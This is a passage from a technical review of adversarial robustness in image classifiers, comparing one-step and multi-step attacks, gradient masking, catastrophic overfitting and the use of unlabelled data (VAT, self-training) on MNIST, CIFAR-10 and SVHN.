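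Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, ran the complementary experiment on MNIST. They kept 1,000 labelled training images fixed and trained networks against one-step attacks at five budgets, with three random starts for each. At the largest budget, FGSM reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network by 85.6 points and that of a network trained on FGSM by 32.6. However, they raised the training and attack budgets together, so the results do not show the effect of either alone. An experiment would have to vary the label count, training budget and attack size independently to isolate the effect of labels.

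It would also need a control trained on the labelled images alone at each label count, with the same network and as much tuning as the other methods. Shinoda and colleagues did train a fully supervised network, but only to compare how strongly predictions changed under virtual adversarial perturbations of length 5. The ladder's predictions changed less than the supervised network's, and VAT's changed least. This measure can't replace an attack, because LVAC was smoother by it than LVAC-LW, yet LVAC-LW had the lower L∞ error at every label count.

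Several attack sizes are necessary because robustness can end abruptly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trained an MNIST network against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that size. If more labels moved such a drop from 0.29 to 0.31, a test at 0.3 would show a large gain, while tests at 0.2 or 0.4 would show almost none. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) accordingly compares defences over a range of attack sizes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also advises checking that larger attack sizes cause more errors and that accuracy eventually falls to the level of guessing. These checks might have exposed a fault in the attacks on the ladder network.

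Two easy changes would make the results clearer. Each smaller labelled set could be part of the next larger one, so that differences between samples of digits would matter less. The test could also record whether each image was classified correctly before and after the attack, so that the images misclassified because of the attack could be counted directly instead of inferred by subtracting averages.

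Such an experiment would have been practical for VAT even in 2017. At the median speed Shinoda reported, training one network took about 43 minutes. Three label counts and four training budgets, with five runs of each combination, make 60 networks, or about 43 hours of training. Testing more attack sizes requires no retraining.

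## Why surviving a one-step attack came to count for less, 2017 to 2020

Shinoda's attacks each took a single gradient step. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups showed that a network can withstand a one-step attack and still misclassify almost every image under a multi-step one. VAT's error of 10.6% with 1,000 labels therefore became weaker evidence of robustness than it had seemed in 2017, though the ladder network's 53.2% remained good evidence of vulnerability.

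### Many small steps

The usual multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used both to train networks and to test them. Despite its name, it climbs the loss. For an L∞ budget of ε it works as follows:

1. Change each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε. This gives the starting point x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the labelled loss at the current point, not at the original image.
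3. Move every pixel by a small amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, return it to that limit. This is the projection, Π.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Steps 2 to 4 together are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

Testers often run the attack from several random starting points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

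An example with a single pixel shows what one long step can miss. Suppose an attacker may brighten a black pixel by up to 0.3, and the loss of a two-class classifier depends on the change r as L(r) = 0.3 + 12r − 40r². The classifier is wrong wherever the loss exceeds log 2, about 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability below one half.

```
Change  Loss
0.00    0.3   ███            right (clean image)
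0.05    0.8   ████████       wrong
0.10    1.1   ███████████    wrong
0.15    1.2   ████████████   wrong (PGD stops here)
0.20    1.1   ███████████    wrong
0.25    0.8   ████████       wrong
0.30    0.3   ███            right (FGM lands here)
```

The slope at the clean image is 12, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 3.9 at the full step, but the actual loss there is 0.3, the same as before the attack. FGM has stepped past all the points that the model misclassifies. PGD with steps of 0.05 reaches a wrong answer on its first step and the top of the curve after three. With a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.3, FGM would also have succeeded.

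FGM also sets the direction of every pixel's change from the gradient at the clean image, but the direction that increases the loss for one pixel may reverse once the other pixels have changed. Only an attack that recomputes the gradient can account for this.

The loss surface could in principle have so many separate peaks that PGD would rarely find a high one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. The paper conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which was somewhat too optimistic. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) found that PGD with momentum and a fixed step size tends to stall below the highest loss, whatever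 the step size, and that a version without a fixed step size was a stronger attack. Accuracy under PGD is therefore still an upper limit on true robustness, though usually a much tighter one than accuracy under FGM. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

### Label leaking

The first clear sign of trouble was a network that classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on FGSM examples from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network correctly classified 76.6% of clean test images, 87.0% of images under FGSM with a budget of 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and 88.7% with a budget of 8 levels.

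Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes to the image, so those changes carry information about the label that a network can learn to use. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or when it took many steps. They therefore advised against testing with FGSM and correct labels. One alternative they suggested was to maximise the difference between the predictions for the clean and altered images, as VAT does.

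They also trained networks on a one-step attack that lacks this flaw and moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy under the same attack was 73.9%, a few points below accuracy on clean images. The training gave almost no protection against the multi-step version of the attack, under which accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

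Label leaking probably had little effect on the MNIST results. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. VAT also builds its training perturbations without labels, so it cannot leak them in this way. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported higher accuracy on attacked than on clean images even when the attack did not use true labels, so something other than the label was making the attack fail. For small perturbation budgets, the one-step direction had come to lower the loss slightly instead of raising it.

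### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the failure by noting that one-step adversarial training can reach a low loss in two ways. The intended way is for the network to become robust, so that no change within the budget does much harm. The other is for the loss surface to curve so sharply near each image that the gradient there no longer points towards harmful changes. In that case, which is a form of gradient masking, the attack produces weak examples and the network can reach a low loss without resisting strong ones.

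Tramèr and colleagues tested Kurakin's network, which had been trained on the least-likely-class attack. Its error was 22.0% on clean images and only 26.6% under the one-step attack with a budget of 16 levels. When they used half the budget for a random step before computing the gradient, the error rose to 64.8%, although the total budget and the number of gradients were unchanged. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step raised the error only to 58.3%, so the gradient at the clean image was less useful than a random direction.

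The network's gradients were on average larger than an ordinary network's, so it was not simply flat near the images. It also had not become resistant to one-step changes in general. It misclassified 36.3% of one-step examples computed on a different, ordinary network, a higher error than on those computed from its own gradients.

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3. The one most like Shinoda's had four fully connected layers of 300 units. Its error was 25.5% under FGSM and 47.5% when a random step came first. Without adversarial training, the same network had errors of 92.4% and 95.4%, so the training did give some protection, but much less than the FGSM result suggested.

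One convolutional network was trained with some input pixels deleted at random, and its error was 11.6% without the random step and 11.1% with it. When no pixels were deleted, the corresponding errors were 4.3% and 40.6%. The deletion apparently made masking less likely in this network, though it did little for the others. The ladder network and the hybrids also train on randomly damaged inputs, but they use Gaussian noise, which Tramèr and colleagues did not test.

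VAT could in principle have the same problem. Its penalty is low if predictions are stable for all perturbations within the budget, but it is also low if the short search for an adversarial direction finds a harmless one. The ladder network does not train on an attack, so its training does not similarly reward weakening one, though masking could still arise by accident.

### Sudden collapse

Random steps can expose masking, but adding them to training did not reliably make networks robust. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST, and the resulting network was over 90% accurate under the randomised one-step attack but only 18.0% accurate under PGD with 20 steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, repeated this training ten times with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so some of the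 networks must have been fairly robust and others hardly robust at all.

Wong and colleagues found that the details of the random step mattered. They started each attack at a random point anywhere within the budget and then took a full-sized gradient step. On MNIST this raised average accuracy under PGD to 86.2% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.75 points. For smaller changes, up to 0.1, they checked the result by exact verification, which proves that no change within the budget alters the answer. A network trained this way was provably correct on 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for one trained on PGD. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, so a one-step method like VAT will not necessarily fail.

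On CIFAR-10 the same group trained a residual network with a budget of 8 levels. Plain FGSM training gave 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. Adding a random start and a slightly longer step raised accuracy under PGD to 46.06%. Training on seven-step PGD gave 50.69% but took over five times as long.

The network was reasonably robust for part of the training, and then its accuracy under PGD fell to zero within a couple of passes through the data. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked accuracy under both attacks through such a collapse. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Accuracy under FGSM had been a good guide to robustness until then, but anyone who looked only at that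 figure after the collapse would have thought the defence had suddenly become about twice as good.

The table sets these results beside two networks that trained on multi-step attacks.

| Training | Budget | One-step accuracy | Multi-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, FGSM (Kurakin and colleagues) | 16 levels | 87.0% | not reported |
| ImageNet, least likely class (Kurakin and colleagues) | 16 levels | 73.9% | 1.5% |
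| MNIST, randomised step (Tramèr and colleagues) | 0.3 | over 90% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM before collapse (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 8 levels | 43.5% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM after collapse (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 8 levels | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, PGD (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*) | 0.3 | 95.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*) | 8 levels | 56.1% | 45.8% |

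Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples in which every pixel changed by exactly the full budget, as in FGSM. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential. They argue instead that a random start helps by making the total change shorter on average, because the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with its step reduced from 8 levels to 7 did as well as FGSM with a random start, which supports this explanation.

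They measured the linearity of a network by comparing its gradient at an image with its gradient at a random point nearby. The two gradients pointed in similar directions before the collapse and in nearly unrelated directions after it. Penalizing this disagreement prevented the collapse, even for larger budgets. With random starts alone, accuracy under PGD was again zero at a budget of 10 levels. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise found that a random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass to the 70th. Researchers were still studying the problem in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025).

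If long steps cause masking, VAT should produce less of it than FGSM training on MNIST, particularly with 1,000 labels. VAT's image budgets in Shinoda's test were 5.0 and 2.5 in L2, whereas an unclipped FGSM step of 0.3 has an L2 length of 8.4. Only a test with a multi-step attack could confirm that VAT produces less masking.

### Costs that smooth predictions

Stability training is the closest well-known method to the noise costs in this literature. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) added Gaussian noise to each image and penalised the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and noisy copies. The ordinary labelled loss applied only to the clean copy, because applying it to noisy copies had led to underfitting. Abbas and colleagues analysed the same cost, apart from the choice of distance, as a penalty on squared derivatives.

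Stability training, which explicitly trains a network to make stable predictions, gave almost no protection against a strong attack on CIFAR-10. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports 94.64% accuracy on clean images and 0.15% under a 20-step attack for a network trained this way. Uesato and colleagues took these figures from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and did not repeat the test. They give no one-step accuracy for the network, so the result does not show whether FGM would have been misleading.

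The failure is not surprising, because by the earlier linear calculation an attack on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, moves a score about 55 times as far as typical noise of the same length. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar result on ImageNet when they replaced the attacks in training with random changes of up to 16 levels. Accuracy under FGSM was then 32% to 33%, slightly lower than the 36.7% of an ordinary network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) used stability training in a defence, but combined it with noise at test time and explicitly did not claim robustness for stability training alone.

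Smoothing can still make a network robust to multi-step attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* also penalised the difference between predictions for an image and an altered copy, but used a multi-step attack to search for the worst alteration. Its network was 61.06% accurate under FGSM and, according to Uesato and colleagues, 57.11% accurate under 20 steps. The two networks may differ in other ways, but the gap between 0.15% and 57% must come largely from how the alteration was chosen. VAT falls between the two methods because it searches for a harmful direction but takes only one step to find it.

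Logit pairing seemed to work at first. Logits are the scores that a network converts into probabilities. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) combined PGD training on ImageNet with a penalty on differences between the logits for a clean image and for an attacked copy. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the accuracy of such a network to 0.6% with a targeted attack, which tries to produce a particular wrong answer. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attack only had to run PGD for enough steps, and the penalty had made the loss surface bumpier.

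*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) also examined two variants that need less computation. One penalised differences between the logits of unrelated clean images, and the other penalised large logits. Both made adversarial examples harder for gradient attacks to find but did not remove them. Adversarial logit pairing gave some robustness, but much less than its inventors had reported. The results also depended heavily on PGD's settings, so a multi-step attack with too few steps can overstate robustness, as FGM can.

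### Warning signs

By 2018 masking was common even among defences that had passed multi-step tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. PGD training was one of the two exceptions. The study lists five signs that a network's gradients are misleading attacks:

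- A one-step attack causes more errors than a multi-step attack.
- Attacks that do not use the network's gradients work better than attacks that do.
- Some images survive even when the attack has no limit on its budget.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not cause more errors.

An ideal attack never does worse with more steps or a larger budget, because the attacker could stop after one step or leave part of the budget unused. Yet the accuracy of Kurakin's label-leaking network rose as the budget grew from 2 levels to 8. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives a more extreme example, an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy on attacked images with an L∞ budget of 0.7. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey,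 which contains no information about the original image.

A failed check can also mean that the attack is faulty. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that a multi-step attack that does worse than a one-step attack is often incorrect, and recommends plotting the loss after each step. If the loss does not mostly rise during the attack, a smaller step size may help. Passing every check is weaker evidence than failing one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although some networks that mask their gradients show none of them.

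Shinoda's results cover too few attack settings for most of these checks, but the ladder network with 50 labels fails one of them, because its error was higher under L2 than under L∞. Testing each network on examples made against the others, as Miyato and colleagues did, would have been an easy additional check because it required no more training.

### What a one-step error still establishes

None of this makes FGM results meaningless. Uesato and colleagues distinguish the error under the worst change within the budget from the error under a particular attack. The worst change does at least as much harm as any other, so

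error under FGM ≤ error under the worst change.

A high FGM error is therefore enough to show that a model is not robust. The ladder network with 1,000 labels misclassified 53.2% of images after a single step, so its worst-case error within the same budget is at least 53.2%. (This assumes that every attacked image is a valid image within the budget, so the bound would fail if a software fault produced undefined pixels.) VAT's 10.6% is also a minimum, and judging from this figure alone, its worst-case error could be anywhere from 10.6% to 100%.

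FGM also cannot reliably rank two defences, because the error it measures is only a minimum, which may be close to the true error for one defence and far below it for the other. The ranking reversed in an experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, who were looking for a remedy for masking. They trained a network partly on attacks computed against other, fixed networks, whose gradients it could not influence. Its error under a one-step attack on its own gradients rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, but its highest error under attacks transferred from other networks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%.

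When a network's gradients are reliable, FGM can substitute for PGD with much less computation. It needs one gradient per image, while the PGD test that Wong and colleagues used needs up to 500. For the PGD-trained networks in the table, and for the FGSM network before its collapse, results under the two attacks differed by 3 to 10 points. Comparing FGM errors across label counts could therefore be informative if a PGD test on a few of the networks first confirmed that the gap was small and stable.

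A one-step attack is also a realistic threat in some settings, especially when the attacker has no access to the network and must compute the attack on a substitute. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM examples transferred best between networks. When each pixel could change by up to 16 levels, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 network also fooled a second one trained separately, compared with 46% and 13% for two multi-step attacks. But a test of this threat should use examples computed on another network, and Shinoda's attack used each network's own gradients. An attacker who has those gradients can usually take more steps. Even an attacker with time to compute only one gradient could take a random step first, which raised the error of an ordinary Inception v3 network from 69.6% to 80.0%.

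On MNIST, a model can resist even a stronger attack without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary convolutional network, rounded every pixel to black or white before classification, and found an error of at most 11.4% under a multi-step attack with a budget of 0.3. That is close to the error of VAT, trained with 1,000 labels, under a one-step attack.

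## Unlabelled data under stronger attacks, 2018 to 2019

Training on PGD examples made networks resist multi-step attacks, but mostly on the images they had trained on. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 this way. Under attack, it classified nearly all its training images correctly but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly, so its ordinary accuracy generalised much better than its robustness. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the dataset was too small. In 2019 four groups independently studied whether extra training images need labels, and all four included VAT or a closely related method in their experiments.

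### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved their point in a simple model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d features

x = yθ + σz,

where θ is a fixed vector of length √d and z is standard Gaussian noise. The noise level σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so with many features each one is mostly noise. A linear classifier with weights w answers with the sign of w·x.

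One labelled example (x, y) is enough to get a clean error of at most 1% with high probability. Setting the classifier's weights to w = yx gives θ plus noise. Each feature is only weak evidence of the class, but the classifier adds up the evidence from all d features.

The same classifier can fail badly under attack, as a rough calculation shows. The useful part of the score, w·θ, is about d. An L∞ attack can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁. After one example the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so ‖w‖₁ is roughly σd, and the attack succeeds once εσ exceeds about 1. Averaging yx over n labelled examples divides the noise by √n, so the attack fails if n is larger than about ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, resisting the attack takes on the order of ε²√d labelled examples.

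Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many labelled examples suffice for budgets up to 1/4, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected error under attack is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to random guessing when d is large. The attacker in this proof applies one fixed change to every example of a class, so the attack does not depend on the classifier.

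The theorem does not give the number of images CIFAR-10 would need, because its constants are unspecified and photographs are not Gaussian clusters. But it has some support in practice. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on SVHN subsets of different sizes, clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a model in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. MNIST images are close to this model, so they concluded that L∞ robustness is unusually easy to learn on MNIST. Shinoda's test may therefore be a poor guide to how many labels are needed for photographs.

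### One label and many unlabelled examples

In the Gaussian model, the extra examples do not need labels. Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones of order ε²√d are enough for 1% error under attack. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Build a classifier from the single labelled example, as above. Its clean error is below 1% with high probability.
2. Use it to give every unlabelled example a pseudo-label ŷ.
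3. Average ŷx over the unlabelled examples, and use the result as the weights of a new classifier.

Nearly all the pseudo-labels are correct, so the average is close to what true labels would have given. But each pseudo-label depends on the noise in its own example, so the noise might not cancel out in the average. Uesato and colleagues dealt with this in their proof by bounding the average noise for every possible assignment of signs to the examples.

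Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar result for harder problems, where training even a mediocre clean classifier takes n₀ labels. About ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled examples are then enough, even if the first classifier gets a third of the pseudo-labels wrong. If e is the share of wrong pseudo-labels, the average in step 3 is (1 − 2e)θ plus noise, so wrong labels shorten the useful part of the weights but don't change its direction. With a third of the labels wrong, the useful part is a third as long, and about nine times as many examples compensate for this.

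Carmon and colleagues also considered the case where some unlabelled examples belong to neither class. If only a fraction α of the examples is relevant, the method needs 1/α² times as many in total, or four times as many when half are irrelevant. They proved that this use of pseudo-labels, known as self-training, cannot avoid the increase.

In their version, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*) took the direction in which the unlabelled examples vary most, which is close to either θ or −θ, and used one labelled example to choose between the two. This required no pseudo-labels, but their proof needs on the order of d unlabelled examples, far more than √d. It shows that unlabelled data can locate the boundary while the label identifies which class is on each side. Real images may not form two neat clusters, in which case unlabelled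 data may locate the wrong boundary.

### The part of robust error that needs no labels

A second argument holds for any data and any classifier f. Suppose an attack changes x to x′ and the prediction f(x′) is wrong. Then either the prediction for x was already wrong, or the attack changed it. Therefore

error under the worst attack ≤ P(f(x) ≠ y) + P(f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ within the budget).

Uesato and colleagues call the first term the classification loss and the second the smoothness loss. Only the classification loss uses the label y, so unlabelled images can help reduce the smoothness loss.

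The inequality counts an image twice if the classifier gets it wrong and an attack can also change the classifier's answer. The exact split used to calculate excess error for Shinoda's networks avoids this double counting, but the inequality has the advantage that its second part needs no labels.

The second term is usually the larger problem for robust networks. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 13% of test images without any attack, and the attack made it misclassify another 40%. Zhai and colleagues gave the inequality a statistical form, in which the number of labelled examples affects only how well one can estimate the classification part.

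VAT's loss is a differentiable stand-in for the smoothness loss, so the inequality is a good argument for VAT only if the search finds the most harmful perturbation within the allowed size.

### Four thousand labels on CIFAR-10

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images, and on SVHN with 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled. They held out another 10,000 training images from each dataset for validation, so they had more labels for choosing settings than for training. The test attack took 20 gradient steps within an L∞ limit of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and about 2.6 levels on SVHN.

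They compared several ways of using the unlabelled images. The method with *online targets* is essentially VAT with a longer search of ten PGD steps. The method with *fixed targets* first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and uses it to pseudo-label the rest. It then trains a new network with PGD adversarial training, treating the pseudo-labels as true. A third method combines the two costs. They also tested VAT with a search of a single FGSM step.

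| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack | SVHN, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| VAT, one step | about 39.0% | about 81.3% |
| Online targets, ten steps | about 45.4% | about 82.9% |
| Both targets combined | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| True labels for all images | 55.5% | 86.2% |

The approximate figures are calculated by subtraction, using the differences Uesato and colleagues report. Fixed targets did much better than online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, and about as well on SVHN.

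Unlabelled images were nearly as useful as labelled ones. Uesato and colleagues reported that they captured 97.6% of the improvement from labelled ones on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on SVHN, but those figures appear to be ratios of the final accuracies. Measured from the label-only starting points, the shares are about 94% and 91%, which is still high.

The result also held for L2 attacks. With a budget of 0.435 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 47.3% with labelled images alone, 66.3% with unlabelled images added and 70.3% with all labels. With a budget of 0.87, the gain from unlabelled images was about 21 points.

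Other attacks were stronger than the 20-step attack. On a larger network that Uesato and colleagues trained later, accuracy was 63.65% under the 20-step attack, 61.10% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random starts, and 56.30% under an attack that aimed at each wrong class in turn. They did not report the strongest attack for the experiments with few labels, so the accuracies in the table are probably several points too high. The order of the methods is less doubtful. VAT may be an exception, because training on one-step attacks can mask gradients.

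### VAT with one step

Under a 20-step attack, VAT training beat the label-only baselines by about 6.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.3 on SVHN. Replacing its single step with ten PGD steps added another 6.4 and 1.6 points, respectively. The one-step loss on unlabelled images therefore gave some protection on both datasets, and on SVHN it gave most of the gain that ten steps did. This may be because the perturbation limit on SVHN was only about a third as large as on CIFAR-10.

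For online targets, Uesato and colleagues used ten-step PGD adversarial training on the labelled images. They do not specify a separate labelled loss for VAT, and they describe the length of the search as the main difference between the two methods, so the VAT arm most likely treated labelled images the same way. If so, the 39% and 81% figures are for a mixture of VAT and ordinary adversarial training. Original VAT, which trains on clean labelled images, might do much worse.

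The gain over the baselines is still informative. The baselines also used multi-step adversarial training on the labelled images, so the unlabelled images and their one-step cost must account for most of the difference. Uesato and colleagues did not report clean accuracies for this comparison, so part of the gain may come from better classification rather than greater smoothness.

Zhai and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got a very different result. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 or 10,000 labels and used the other training images without labels. To compute the training cost, they attacked every image, using the true label if there was one and the network's current top prediction otherwise. They tried both seven-step and one-step attacks in training, and tested all networks with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8 levels.

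| Training | Clean, 5,000 labels | Attacked, 5,000 labels | Clean, 10,000 labels | Attacked, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, labelled images only | 60.57% | 30.54% | 73.79% | 37.48% |
| Seven steps, all images | 60.46% | 33.54% | 73.35% | 42.48% |
| One step, all images | 67.14% | 0.12% | 78.64% | 2.27% |

With all 50,000 labels, PGD training reached 85.40% clean accuracy and 49.99% under attack. Among the methods trained with few labels, the one-step version had the best clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Its accuracy under attack was 0.13% and 2.22% even on its own training images, so a shortage of data cannot explain its lack of robustness.

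Zhai and colleagues describe the one-step version as almost equivalent to VAT and conclude that robustness requires more steps. The contrast with Uesato's VAT arm suggests a narrower conclusion, that one-step attacks are not enough when used on labelled and unlabelled images alike. In Zhai's version the labelled images received only one-step attacks, so training would not have penalised a network whose gradients pointed such attacks in the wrong direction. If Uesato's labelled images did receive PGD attacks, those attacks could have prevented this failure.

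A simpler explanation for much of the failure might be that the changes used in one-step training were too small. Zhai and colleagues give their PGD step size as 2 levels. If they kept it for the one-step version, that network trained on changes a quarter as large as those in the test, or not much larger if the attack had a random start. One-step training with a full step of 8 levels would have distinguished between the two explanations, as would a test under a one-step attack.

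The seven-step results support the split into classification and smoothness. With 10,000 labels, adding unlabelled images did not improve clean accuracy, which stayed 12 points below the level reached with all 50,000 labels. However, among the images that the network classified correctly, the share it still classified correctly under attack rose from 50.8% to 57.9%, compared with 58.5% when all 50,000 labels were used. The unlabelled images thus closed nearly the whole gap in smoothness.

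The gains on MNIST were much smaller. Accuracy under attack rose from 96.89% to 97.31% with 5,000 labels and from 97.64% to 98.01% with 10,000. There was little room for improvement, since PGD training with all the labels gave 98.84%.

### Fewer labels and wrong labels

Uesato and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with fewer than 4,000 labels. Accuracy under the 20-step attack was 47.7% with 1,000 labels, 51.9% with 2,000 and 54.1% with 4,000, compared with 55.5% when all 36,000 training images had labels. Each increase in labels added less accuracy than the one before, even though the last was ninefold. With 1,000 labels, the network was still 15 points more accurate under attack than one trained on 4,000 labelled images alone.

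The split explains this pattern well. More labels mostly reduce the classification part, and an ordinary classifier already learns a good deal from a few thousand labels. The smoothness part depends on the total number of images, which hardly changes when more of them are labelled.

Uesato and colleagues reported a label-only network only at 4,000 labels, so these figures do not show whether the benefit of unlabelled images grows or shrinks with the number of labels. Zhai and colleagues' seven-step method beat training on labelled images alone by 3.0 points with 5,000 labels and by 5.0 points with 10,000, even though fewer unlabelled images remained in the second case. With more labels, the network's own predictions were more often right, which may have made them better targets. But Zhai and colleagues did not report variation between runs, so the two-point difference may be noise.

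To test how much wrong pseudo-labels matter, Uesato and colleagues split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half. They used one half only to train the classifier that assigned the pseudo-labels. They varied this classifier's error rate from 48% down to 7% by training it on between 500 and 20,000 images. They then trained the robust network on the other half, with 4,000 true labels and 16,000 pseudo-labels. In a second series of experiments, they replaced correct labels with random wrong ones.

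Accuracy under attack hardly changed as the classifier's error rate rose from 7% to 23%. With 48% of the pseudo-labels wrong, accuracy under attack was still 6.3 points higher than the best result from labelled images alone. Random mistakes did even less harm, and accuracy fell by less than 10 points when half the labels were wrong. Ordinary training was much more sensitive, with clean accuracy falling by about 0.78 points for each additional percentage point of classifier error.

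Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the smoothness loss. An image of a cat labelled "dog" teaches the network the wrong class, but training on attacked versions of the image still teaches it to give the same answer for nearby images. A related reason comes from the Gaussian model, where scattered labelling errors weaken the signal without changing its direction.

Wrong pseudo-labels may also do little harm because the images that a weak classifier mislabels are probably difficult ones, close to a decision boundary. A robust network would often misclassify these images under attack even if trained with the right labels, so the wrong labels reduce its accuracy under attack only slightly. This would not explain the tolerance of random mistakes, which fall on easy images as well.

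This tolerance has some bearing on VAT, which trains on the network's own predictions. Wrong predictions make its cost term less useful, but not useless. However, the evidence comes from fixed pseudo-labels. VAT's targets change during training, so its mistakes, unlike those in fixed labels, can reinforce themselves.

### Self-training compared with VAT

Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Their method, robust self-training, resembles Uesato's fixed-target method. They used an ordinary classifier with 96.0% clean accuracy to assign the pseudo-labels. They then trained the final network on the loss for clean images plus six times a smoothness penalty, the KL divergence between the predictions for an image and for its attacked version. They generated the attacks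 with ten PGD steps.

They also adapted VAT by applying the same smoothness penalty to the unlabelled images without any pseudo-labels. This version used the ten-step search too, so it tests how well VAT's penalty works when the search is good. The table gives accuracies under PGD with 40 steps, five random starts and a budget of 8 levels. The last column is the difference between the first two.

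| Network and training | Clean | Attacked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% | 29.5 points |
| Large, VAT cost on unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% | 26.7 points |
| Large, robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% | 27.2 points |
| Small, labelled images only | 81.3% | 52.1% | 29.2 points |
| Small, VAT cost on unlabelled images | 81.5% | 53.6% | 27.9 points |

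The first network is the published model from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and is somewhat larger than the two below it. The two smaller networks are directly comparable, and between them the VAT cost added 1.5 points under attack.

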